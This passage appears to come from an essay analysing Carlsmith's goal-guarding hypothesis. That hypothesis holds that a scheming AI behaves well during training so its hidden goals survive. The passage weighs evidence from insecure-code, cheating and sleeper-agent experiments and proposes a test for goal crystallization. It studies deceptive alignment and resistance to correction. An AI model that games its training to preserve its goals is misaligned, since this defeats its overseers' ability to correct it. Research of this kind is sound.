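Carlsmith also doubts that training can improve a model's skills without affecting its goals. In one of his examples, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make the altruist more likely to stack successfully. The altruist might come to love stacking bricks for its own sake. If a network uses some of the same weights for its goals and its skills, training that improves the skills could also change the goals. Training might also favor models that don't spend effort on deception. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes strict crystallization from a looser claim that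 goals keep changing, but too little to make the strategy pointless.

The experiments with insecure code and cheating show that misbehavior can survive on inputs that later training doesn't cover well. Limited coverage is enough to explain the chat and agentic results, so the experiments don't show that a model preserved a goal by behaving well during that training.

Unlike most backdoors, a hidden goal would also be active throughout training. A model that behaves well to serve a goal uses that goal each time it decides how to act. The weights involved could therefore receive a gradient even if the goal's exact content made no difference to its behavior. Anthropic's sleeper agents with written reasoning are the closest planted case, but researchers trained that reasoning into them directly.

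Good behavior on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that behavior elsewhere stays the same either. The elephant test showed this, although its training answers came from another model, which left some differences to learn.

Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers the goal-guarding hypothesis well suited to experiments. One could take several copies of a model with a known goal, train them separately on tasks where many goals lead to the same behavior, and then test them where those goals lead to different choices. If all the copies kept the original goal, that would support crystallization. Unrelated goals would suggest random drift, while convergence on one new goal would mean that training had favored it even though the tasks did not.
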